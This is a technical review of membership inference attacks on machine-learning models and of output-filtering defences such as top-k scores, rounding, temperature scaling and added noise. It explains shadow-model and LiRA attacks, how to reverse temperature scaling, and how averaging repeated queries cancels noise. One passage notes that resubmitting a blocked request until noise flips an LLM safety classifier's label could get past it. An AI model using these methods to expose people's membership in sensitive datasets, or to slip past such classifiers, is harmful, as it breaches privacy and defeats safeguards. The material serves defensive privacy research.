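# Limiting and adding noise to prediction outputs as a defence against membership inference

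## How a prediction interface reveals who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out from a machine-learning model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker does not need to see inside the model. Many operators run their models as a service that returns a prediction for each record a customer submits, and the attacker can be one of those customers. That makes the interface an obvious place for a defence, because the operator can change what the service returns without changing the trained model.

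Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier returns a list of probabilities, one per class, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) named the prediction vector in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. These probabilities, also called scores, add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea of the attack to earlier work in genomics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal that a person's genome was in a dataset.

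Whether membership matters depends on what the training records have in common. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that links cancer patients' bodily measurements to their reaction to a drug. Every training record came from a cancer patient, so an attacker who already has a woman's measurements and can establish that her record was among them learns that she has cancer, even though the model predicts only drug reactions. Hu and colleagues cite a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that classes such an inference as a confidentiality violation, and legal scholarship arguing that these attacks make it more likely that a model itself counts as personal data under European law.

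### From scores to a decision

A classifier first computes one raw number per class, the logit. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the score of class i is

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

In an invented example, a model predicts whether a patient will respond to a drug well, partly or not at all. For a patient in the training data, the logits might be 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. For a similar patient outside the training data, they might be 3, 2 and 1, giving 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Both patients respond well, so both predictions are correct, but the model's confidence is much higher for the first patient.

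This happens because training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the training records. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, which is 0.07 for the first patient and 0.41 for the second. Hu and colleagues note that training typically passes over the same records tens or hundreds of times. Each pass further reduces the loss on those records, but the loss on other records falls only to the extent that the model has learned patterns that also hold outside the training set. A model overfits when it performs clearly better on its training records than on new ones.

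The simplest way to exploit the difference is to set a threshold. An attacker who knows that the victim responded well to the drug looks up the score for that class and calls her a member if the score is above, say, 0.8. Other versions apply the threshold to the loss or to the entropy of the prediction vector, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the classes.

But where does the 0.8 come from? The attacker does not know who the members are, so they cannot calibrate on the target model itself. Shokri and colleagues got around this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target on data of their own choosing:

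1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on them, if possible with the same algorithm or the same commercial service.
2. They query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records that they kept out of its training.
3. They mark each returned prediction vector "in" or "out".
4. They train a further classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of vector apart, and apply it to the target's prediction vector for the victim's record.

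In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) dropped the attack model and used a shadow model only to pick the best threshold for each class. Their method did at least as well as the more elaborate attacks on most of the models they tested.

Membership inference can work even without real records similar to the training data. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that Google's prediction service had trained to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. When they trained the shadow models on real shopping records, 93.5% of the records the attack labelled as members were in the target's training data. They then tried synthetic records, made by altering random inputs until the target classified them with some confidence. This took an average of 156 queries per record. About 90% of the attack's member labels were still correct, but it now identified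 only about half of the members.

### The gap attack

One attack needs no scores. It calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed this attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues named it the gap attack because its success follows directly from the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data.

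The derivation takes two lines. Suppose that half of the records in question are members. On the members, the attacker is right whenever the model is right, so at a rate equal to the training accuracy. On the non-members, the attacker is right whenever the model is wrong, at a rate of 1 minus the test accuracy. Averaging the two gives

attack accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

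Song and Mittal trained a classifier on shopping records, and it reached 99.8% accuracy on its training data and 80.9% on new data. From these two figures, the formula predicts an attack accuracy of 59.45%, and they measured 59.5%.

The gap attack requires only the predicted label and the record's true label, which the attacker normally has as part of the record. A filter that leaves predicted labels unchanged therefore does not weaken the attack, however much it scrambles the scores. Such defences cannot push an attacker's accuracy below that of the gap attack. Researchers still use it as the baseline for new attacks that use only predicted labels, for example in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

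The table below compares two attacks to estimate how much the scores add beyond the gap attack. Shokri and colleagues report training and test accuracy for several models trained by Google's service, along with the precision of their shadow-model attack, which is the share of records it identified as training data that were in the training set. The last column gives the precision the gap attack would have on the same model, calculated as training accuracy / (training accuracy + test accuracy).

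| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision with scores | Precision of gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Shopping, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 | 0.603 |
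| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 | 0.564 |

The scores add practically nothing to the attack when there are two classes, but with 100 shopping classes they turn a weak attack into a very good one. The difference between the last two columns is roughly the most that filtering the scores could remove. The rest of the attack's advantage remains as long as the model returns labels.

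Overfitting is not the whole explanation, although the table makes it look that way. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but is not necessary for it. They constructed a training procedure that generalises almost as well as the original and still reveals membership to anyone who knows which special queries to send. That procedure was deliberately rigged, but ordinary models show something similar. Among the shopping models of Shokri and colleagues, one trained on Amazon's service was more overfitted than the one trained on Google's, yet leaked less. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that the records still exposed in models that generalise well are often outliers, far from the typical example of their class. An operator who checks only the gap between training and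 test accuracy can therefore miss the unusual people who tend to be most at risk.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Early studies scored an attack by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing gets 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this is the wrong measure, and compared two hypothetical attacks to show why. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everybody else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack A is a serious privacy breach for the users it identifies, while attack B is practically useless.

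"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead of its average accuracy. This is the share of members the attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate correctly flags 100 members and wrongly flags 1 non-member, but its average accuracy is only 55% because it misses 900 members. On Song and Mittal's shopping classifier, the gap attack flags 998 members and 809 non-members. Barely more than half of the records it flags are members, yet its average accuracy is higher, at 59.5%. Ranking the two by average accuracy would therefore make the gap attack look like the greater threat, even though the records it flags are much less likely to be members.

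Testing an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members makes it look more reliable than it would be if non-members were far more common. If an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate correctly identifies 100 of 1,000 members but also wrongly accuses 100 of 100,000 non-members, half of its accusations are wrong. The false-positive rate therefore has to be very low for an accusation to be reliable.

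Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran a simple attack that labels an image a member of the training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold. The attack's average accuracy was about 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which does little harm, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

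Some records are easier to classify than others, so the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.936 is weak evidence of membership for a typical record if models trained without it also give it 0.93, but strong evidence for a very unusual one. Carlini and colleagues therefore built the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which accounts for the difficulty of each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and notes the score p that each gives to the correct class. They rescale each score to log(p/(1 − p)), because the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve, and fit one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. Then they calculate how much likelier the target model's rescaled score is under the first curve than under the second. On the CIFAR-10 model, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive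 rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold identified 0%. The two attacks differed by only about four percentage points in average accuracy.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes true-positive rates at low false-positive rates as the usual way to assess attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treats LiRA as the state-of-the-art attack when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

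Even the better measure is an average over a population, so it can hide leakage about one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. As more people are added to the test, the measured leakage shrinks towards zero, even though that person has no privacy. They recommend measuring the attack on the most exposed records, or on planted records that resemble them.

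### What the operator can change

An operator can limit what the scores reveal without changing the model by returning only the highest few scores or only the label, rounding the scores, or altering them, for example by adding noise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term "confidence masking" for defences that hide or alter the information in the scores while leaving the predicted labels almost unchanged.

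These measures protect the two invented patients less than one might expect. Returning only the top score still gives 0.936 for the member and 0.665 for the non-member. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.9 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 separates them as easily as before. The two answers become identical only when the model returns just the label. Shokri and colleagues found much the same when they tried such filters on real models.

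Altering the output also makes it less useful to legitimate users, and Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, defined two measures of this loss of usefulness. Label loss is the share of queries for which the defence changes the predicted class. They aimed for zero because, they argued, even 1% may be intolerable in finance or health care. Score distortion is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the returned prediction vector. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, when all the probability moves to classes that previously had none. If the service returned 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the first patient instead of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the predicted class would stay the same and the distortion would be 0.236 + 0.153 + 0.083 = 0.472. This wouldn't affect a doctor who reads only the label, but one who wants to know how sure the model is would see a confidence of 70%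 instead of 93.6%.

A defence can work well against attackers who don't know about it but fail against those who do. Aerni and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker fully knows the defence and adjusts to it. In Song and Mittal's version, the attacker applies the same defence to their shadow models and learns from the defended outputs how members and non-members differ. For example, if the filter turns every 0.936 into 0.70 and every 0.665 into 0.60, a threshold of 0.8 no longer separates the two, but the adaptive attacker can lower it to 0.65.

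All of these options filter the model's answer using only that answer and independently generated random numbers, so they cannot add information to it. An attacker who had the original answer could apply the filter themselves, so a single filtered answer never reveals more than a single unfiltered one. This limit applies to one answer at a time, and an attacker can query the model repeatedly.

Suppose the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every score. One noisy answer hardly separates 0.936 from 0.665, which are less than one standard deviation apart. But the average of 100 answers to the same query has a standard deviation of only 0.03, which puts the two patients nine standard deviations apart. The operator can stop this by returning the same noise every time a query is repeated, but the attacker can then send slightly altered copies of the record. Carlini and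 colleagues did this with mirrored and shifted images against an undefended model, and the share of members they identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 5.6% with one query to 8.4% with 18. Hiding the scores does not prevent this either, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the labels returned for many altered copies instead.

A defence at the interface should therefore be judged by what an attacker who knows the filter can still observe across all the queries they can make. Most filters put no proven limit on what the attacker can observe. The exception is noise with a guarantee such as differential privacy, which bounds how much any one training record can change the probability of any given output.

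## Returning fewer or rounder scores: the 2017 tests

Shokri and colleagues were the first to test whether an operator could stop membership inference by limiting what a model returns. They reported the tests in the paper that introduced the shadow-model attack, presented at a security conference in 2017. Most of that paper deals with models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's against models trained on 10,000 shopping records with default settings. Shokri and colleagues needed full control over the model to test defences, so they trained their own neural networks and filtered the outputs.

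### The experiment

The shopping data came from a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science site. Each of the 197,324 records showed which of 600 products a customer had bought. The data had no classes, so Shokri and colleagues grouped similar customers into 100 "purchase styles" and trained the network to predict a customer's style. The hospital data covered 67,330 stays in Texas between 2006 and 2009. Each record had 6,170 yes-or-no features, covering information such as the diagnosis, the cause of injury and the patient's age. The network had to predict which of the 100 most frequent procedures was the patient's main one.

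Both networks were trained on 10,000 records and had a single hidden layer, with 256 units for the shopping data and 1,000 for the hospital data. The shopping network classified 66% of new records correctly, and the hospital network classified 55% correctly.

The attacker could submit records and see the filtered output, but could not see inside the network. The attack used 20 shadow models for the shopping data and 10 for the hospital data. It also used a separate attack model for each class, because a network's confidence depends heavily on a record's class. Half the test records were members, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

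Shokri and colleagues tried four filters:

- Top k returns the k highest scores and drops the others.
- Label only returns the most likely class without its score.
- Rounding cuts each score to d decimal places.
- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number t, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even.

The table gives the attack's accuracy, its precision (the share of flagged records that were members) and its recall (the share of members it flagged).

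| Filter | Shopping: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Hospital: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Top 3 scores | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Top score | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rounding, 3 digits | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
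| Rounding, 1 digit | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Temperature 20 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dropping 97 of the 100 scores had no measurable effect on the attack. Dropping 99 lowered the attack's accuracy by three percentage points on the shopping data and one on the hospital data. Withholding all the scores lowered accuracy much more, but it stayed well above the level of guessing.

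According to the precision and recall figures, the attack on the shopping data became less accurate because it wrongly flagged more non-members. Against the undefended model, it caught practically every member and wrongly flagged about 15% of non-members. When it saw only the top score, it still caught practically every member, but its false alarm rate rose to about 20%. With labels alone, the rate rose to 66%.

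### Why one score is almost enough

Training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 on the training records. Since the scores add up to 1, anyone who sees a top score of 0.98 can work out that the other 99 classes share the remaining 0.02. The filter hides only how that 0.02 is divided, which is of little use for inferring membership.

Later attacks support this. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built an attack that uses the three highest scores and only one shadow model. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, its precision and recall were both 0.95. The original attack, which used ten shadow models and the full prediction vector, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Using more than three scores made no significant difference on most of the datasets they tested.

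A further version of the attack also drops the shadow models. It calls a record a member if its top score is above a threshold. To find the threshold, the attacker sends the model random inputs, which are almost certainly not in the training data, and picks a value that only about 10% of their scores exceed. This attack did only slightly worse than the attacks with a shadow model.

In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) examined which non-members these attacks mistake for members. On a classifier of dog photographs, the misidentified non-members had an average top score of about 0.998, while those correctly rejected averaged about 0.75. The figures barely changed whether the attack used the top score, the top three scores or the entropy of the whole vector, so all three attacks mostly depended on the top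 score.

*Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026) reports a failed attempt to improve on a plain confidence threshold. It tested many quantities computed from the full prediction vector, including the entropy, the margin between the two highest scores and the rank of the correct class, and compared each with the threshold on the same records.

The lower scores are still of some use to an attacker, however. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attacks on image classifiers. The strongest used the full prediction vector and whether the prediction was correct, while the weakest used correctness alone. This is consistent with the attacker's three-point loss on the shopping data when the filter returned one score instead of three.

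Rounding fails for much the same reason as returning only the top k scores. At most 20 of 100 scores can be 0.05 or higher, so rounding to one decimal place turns at least 80 of them into zeros. This leaves little more than the top score, rounded to the nearest tenth. On the shopping data, the attack had the same accuracy, precision and recall with these rounded vectors as with the exact top score alone. A top score rounded to the nearest tenth is precise enough for the attack when many non-members have a top score well below that of a typical member.

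### What a bare label still reveals

Most of the attack's success with the labels on the shopping data can be explained by the gap attack, which calls every correctly classified record a member. If the network classified 99% of its training records correctly, then with its test accuracy of 66%, the gap attack would have a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.99/(0.99 + 0.66) = 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.665. These figures match those in the table, apart from rounding.

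Shokri and colleagues' further explanation is that the network mislabels members and non-members differently. Their attack model receives both the true class and the network's predicted class, so it can learn which mistakes suggest membership. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network sometimes labels hip replacements as knee replacements. If it makes this mistake mostly on members, and gives misclassified non-members a wide variety of other labels, then the label "knee replacement" for a hip replacement patient is evidence of membership.

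On the hospital data, the attack used more than whether the predicted label was correct. A gap attack with the same recall of 0.93 would have had a precision of 0.93/(0.93 + 0.55) = 0.63, and the attack's actual precision was 0.67. The difference is small, and most of the leakage through labels still comes from the network's higher accuracy on its training records.

How much an operator gains by withholding the scores depends on how badly the model overfits. Song and Mittal attacked a hospital model that correctly classified 99.95% of its training records but only 51.77% of new ones. An attack that checked only whether the model classified a record correctly was 74.2% accurate, while their best attack with full scores reached 79.4%. Returning only labels would have lowered the attacker's accuracy by about five points and left most of the problem in place. The 74.2% result uses a single label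 per record, so it doesn't cover attackers who query the labels of many altered copies.

### Temperature scaling can be undone

Of the filters that still return scores, temperature appears to weaken the attack most. At t = 20, it lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.84 on the shopping data and 0.76 on the hospital data. But it removes almost no information, and an attacker who knows the temperature can reverse it.

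With temperature t, the score of class i becomes

e^(zᵢ/t) / (e^(z₁/t) + … + e^(zₙ/t)).

Dividing each logit zᵢ by t replaces e^(zᵢ) with its t-th root. The operator could therefore get the same result by taking the t-th root of each ordinary score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The attacker can reverse this by raising each returned score to the power t and rescaling again.

A temperature of 5 changes the prediction vector (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to about (0.49, 0.31, 0.20). The fifth roots of the original scores are about 0.979, 0.618 and 0.398, and dividing each by their sum, 1.995, gives the new scores. The prediction now looks less certain, but raising the unrounded new scores to the fifth power and rescaling them recovers the original vector.

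Rounding on top of this does not necessarily help. If the service returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about (0.92, 0.07, 0.01). That is close enough for most attacks.

Rounding removes more information when there are many classes and the temperature is high. Suppose one of 100 classes has a score of 0.90 and the others share the remaining 0.10 equally. At t = 20, the top score becomes 0.014 and each of the others 0.010. Rounded to two decimal places, all 100 scores are 0.01, and nobody can recover even the predicted class from them. The operator would then have to return the label separately, and the service would in effect provide only labels.

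Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) make the same point about logits in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, which studies distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, often with a raised temperature. They concluded that scaling the logits cannot make attacks harder in that setting, because an attacker who sees the scaled logits can multiply them by the temperature to recover the originals.

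The attack that Shokri and colleagues ran was a neural network that had to learn to tell members from non-members using the scores it received. Its measured accuracy fell because scaling squeezes those scores into a narrow range and changes what they depend on. If the attacker had reversed the scaling first, the attack model would have received the original vectors, and its accuracy would have returned to 0.92 and 0.83. The drop in the table therefore reflects how scaling affected that attack, and gives an operator little evidence of how much the scaled scores leak. Song and Mittal warn more generally that attacks relying on a trained neural network can understate the leakage, for example because the attacker chose a poor learning rate or the wrong number of layers.

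There is a second reason, which matters for attacks that use only the top score. After scaling, the top score depends strongly on how the rest of the probability is spread. Consider two invented records in a task with 100 classes, again at t = 5:

- The first has a top score of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Its top score becomes 0.06.
- The second has a top score of 0.90 and a runner-up of almost 0.10, with about a millionth for each of the other classes. Its top score becomes 0.13.

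The model was more confident about the first record, but a threshold on the scaled top score would pick the second as more likely to be a member. An attacker who also sees the second-highest score can correct for this. Scaling replaces the ratio between any two scores with its fifth root, so raising the scaled ratio of the top two scores to the fifth power recovers the original ratio, which is about 9,800 for the first record and 9 for the second.

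Hintersdorf and colleagues found this pattern when they applied a temperature of 10 to their dog classifier. They measured the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. The AUC fell from 78% to 70% for the attack on the top score and from 78% to 61% for the attack on the entropy, but rose from 78% to 80% for the attack on the top three scores. They suspect that scaling leaves the pattern among the top three scores intact, and the ratios explain why it would.

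Raising the temperature thus easily lowers attack accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of protection by itself. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also reports that higher temperatures lowered attack accuracy, for face and clothing classifiers trained to withstand deliberately manipulated images. An operator who read only those results might conclude that raising the temperature is an effective defence.

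More recent tests on language models are less encouraging. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares the target's loss on short stretches of text with that of a reference model. Temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced the attack's AUC by less than 2%, because temperature scaling affects both models alike and mostly doesn't change which stretches have the lower loss. A temperature of 1.5 reduced the AUC by 8.8% and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 39%, but the generated text became repetitive and incoherent and drifted off topic. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that generate text by filling in masked words, moderate scaling lowered the AUC of a similar attack from 0.850 to 0.831.

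### Regularisation did better than the filters

For comparison, Shokri and colleagues also tested L2 regularisation, which changes the model itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters. This discourages the large parameter values that a network needs to fit individual records very closely. The attacker in these tests saw the full, unfiltered scores.

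| λ | Shopping: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.0005 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.005 | – | – | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |

With regularisation at λ = 0.001, the attack was less accurate against the hospital model's full scores (0.66) than against the unregularised model's labels alone (0.73), and the regularised model was slightly more accurate at its own task. On the shopping data, the same setting raised the model's accuracy by six points and lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.77. Returning only labels lowered the attack's accuracy further, but customers no longer received scores.

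Regularisation can protect better than the label-only filter because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, which a filter that preserves the labels cannot change. But it needs careful tuning. At λ = 0.005, the attack on the hospital data was close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. On the shopping data, λ = 0.01 gave similar protection with accuracy only three points below that of the undefended model, though nine points below that of the best setting. Hintersdorf and colleagues later reported a result closer to the one on the hospital data. Regularisation cut the AUC of the attacks on their dog classifier from 78% to about 62%, while test accuracy fell from 60% to 48%.

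Only an operator who can retrain the model has this option. They may combine it with a filter, since the two address different parts of the leak.

### What "no cost" meant

Shokri and colleagues wrote that their measures "did not impose any cost on the target model's prediction accuracy". This is almost guaranteed for the output filters, because accuracy is how often the most likely class is correct, and neither dropping the lower scores nor changing the temperature affects which class comes first. Rounding can create ties, as when 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 all become 0.3, but the measured accuracy stayed at 0.66 and 0.55 with rounding too.

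The claim leaves out what customers might do with the scores. In the temperature example, the label loss is zero, but the score distortion is 0.82 out of a maximum of 2. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human expert would now send nearly all cases. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured this kind of damage on their dog classifier using calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A temperature of 10 left the accuracy at 59.69% but raised the calibration error from 25% to 51%. Shokri and colleagues did acknowledge that some of their measures would not suit general-purpose prediction services.

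### How far the figures carry over

The figures come from small networks that had badly overfitted 10,000 records. Choquette-Choo and colleagues noted in 2020 that almost all earlier work had studied small datasets and highly overfitted models. The commercial setting no longer exists, since Google deprecated the prediction service in April 2018.

Better models of the same data leak less. Song and Mittal trained a more accurate shopping classifier on 19,732 records. The gap attack reached 59.5% against it, and their best attack, which used the scores, reached 67.1%. Hiding the scores could therefore lower the best attack's result by at most about 8 points, compared with the 26 points it took off in 2017.

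The equal split between members and non-members also makes the attacks look more precise, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) calls it unrealistic. If only one in ten of the shoppers had been a member, the undefended attack's precision would have been about 43% instead of 87%, and the label-only attack's about 14% instead of 60%. Most guesses that a shopper was a member would therefore have been wrong even without a filter, and returning only the top score would have lowered the share of correct guesses to about 35%.

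## Adding random noise to the scores: tests from 2025 and 2026

Rounding and temperature scaling change every answer by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule can allow for it or undo it. Random noise is harder to undo because the attacker doesn't know which numbers the service drew. In the simplest version, the service draws a random number for each class, adds it to that class's logit and returns the softmax of the results. For the invented patient with logits of 5, 2 and 1, draws of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6 would give 5.4, 1.7 and 1.6. The service would then return scores of 0.955, 0.024 and 0.021 instead of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

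The noise usually comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and produces large values more often. The Laplace density is e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), where the operator chooses the scale b. The standard deviation is √2·b, or 0.71 when b is 0.5.

### A test on safety classifiers

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested Laplace noise on the kind of model that chatbot companies use to flag harmful messages or users in distress. Such a classifier may learn from real conversations about self-harm, so membership alone can reveal something very private. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion, each on 800 to 5,000 examples from public datasets that included emotional-support dialogues and therapy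 transcripts.

The attacker sees the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and also has a reference classifier, trained on similar but separate data. The attack is a simplified form of LiRA:

membership signal = log(target's score for the correct label) − log(reference's score for the correct label).

A high value means that the target is more confident about the example than a model that never saw it.

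The attack selects its targets in a new way. The attacker trains a third classifier on further separate data and attacks only the examples to which this classifier gives the lowest scores for the correct label. Hughes and colleagues describe these examples as lying near the decision boundary, although the rule can also pick examples to which the third classifier confidently assigns the wrong label. A model is unlikely to give the correct label a high score on such an example unless it has memorised it. On a classifier for users who may need emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the flagged training conversations at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as existing attacks did.

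To test the defence, the researchers added Laplace noise to both logits at scales of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. They measured the classifier's accuracy and the attack's AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. Scales of up to 0.1 lowered the AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and accuracy by less than one point. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC against the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so the attack was still useful.

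The trade-off between privacy and accuracy varied considerably between models, and those that leaked most gained the most privacy for each point of accuracy lost. The models also leaked very different amounts before any noise was added. The table gives the AUC of the same attack on classifiers of single messages, with no noise and no selection of victims. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

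| Model | AUC after LoRA | AUC after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.625 | 0.867 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.663 | 0.869 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.653 | 0.855 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.543 | 0.698 |

For the Llama models, the choice of training method made a bigger difference than adding noise of scale 0.5 did for the smallest model. However, LoRA protects less well than the table suggests, because selecting victims raised the AUC for "safe" examples by 0.12 to 0.16. Some operators repeat scarce examples during training. Exact copies raised the AUC of the targeted attack by 0.11 to 0.14, but when Hughes and colleagues used paraphrases instead, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no repetition, and the classifier became more accurate.

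Average accuracy also gives little information about which customers the noise affects. With two classes, the scores depend only on the gap between the two logits, and noise of scale b on each logit gives the gap a standard deviation of 2b. At a scale of 0.5, a message with a true score of 0.95 for "unsafe" would be labelled "safe" about 0.5% of the time, compared with 31% for a message with a true score of 0.60. The errors therefore mostly affect ambiguous messages, and someone whose harmful request was blocked could resubmit it until the noise changed its label to "safe". The operator can avoid this by taking the label from the original logits and adding noise only to the scores, but then the noise doesn't hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

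The sample for the targeted attack was also small. Hughes and colleagues chose 20 examples per label, so different examples could easily shift the AUC by a few points.

### Averaging removes fresh noise

The attacker in this test got only one answer per record. The researchers drew the noise 50 times and averaged the attack's results over the draws, but they never let the attacker average the answers.

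If the service draws fresh, independent noise for each query, an attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same record n times. The logarithm of the ratio of any two scores equals the difference between their noisy logits, so the attacker can calculate that difference from each answer and average the results. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by n, and therefore its standard deviation by √n.

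With Laplace noise of scale 0.5, averaging the outputs of 100 queries reduces the standard deviation on each logit from 0.71 to 0.07. The gap between two logits includes two noise draws, so its standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

In an invented example, the target's gap is 2.0 for a conversation in its training data and would have been 1.2 if the target had not been trained on that conversation. An attacker who sets the threshold halfway between, at 1.6, is wrong about 31% of the time with one noisy answer. The error rate falls to about 2% with 25 answers and is practically zero with 100.

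The same calculation applies to the safety classifiers. Averaging the 50 draws at a scale of 0.5 would have cut the noise about sevenfold, to the level of a single answer at a scale of 0.07. Since scales of up to 0.1 lowered the AUC by only 2 to 5 points, most of the 17-point drop for the smallest Llama model would probably have disappeared. Adding more noise would not solve the problem for long, because an attacker can offset a doubled scale by sending four times as many queries, while legitimate customers, who usually ask once, get twice the noise.

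This weakness was known well before the test. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, warned that an attacker could cancel noise on the logits by repeating a query. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, acknowledge it for their own defence, DynaNoise, which adds more Gaussian noise when the model is more confident. The variance is

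σ₀²(1 + λR),

where σ₀² is the basic variance, λ sets how strongly confidence matters, and R runs from 0 for evenly spread scores to 1 for complete certainty. They assume that customers rarely or never repeat a query, and suggest two remedies if someone does: storing the first noisy answer, or increasing the noise with the number of queries.

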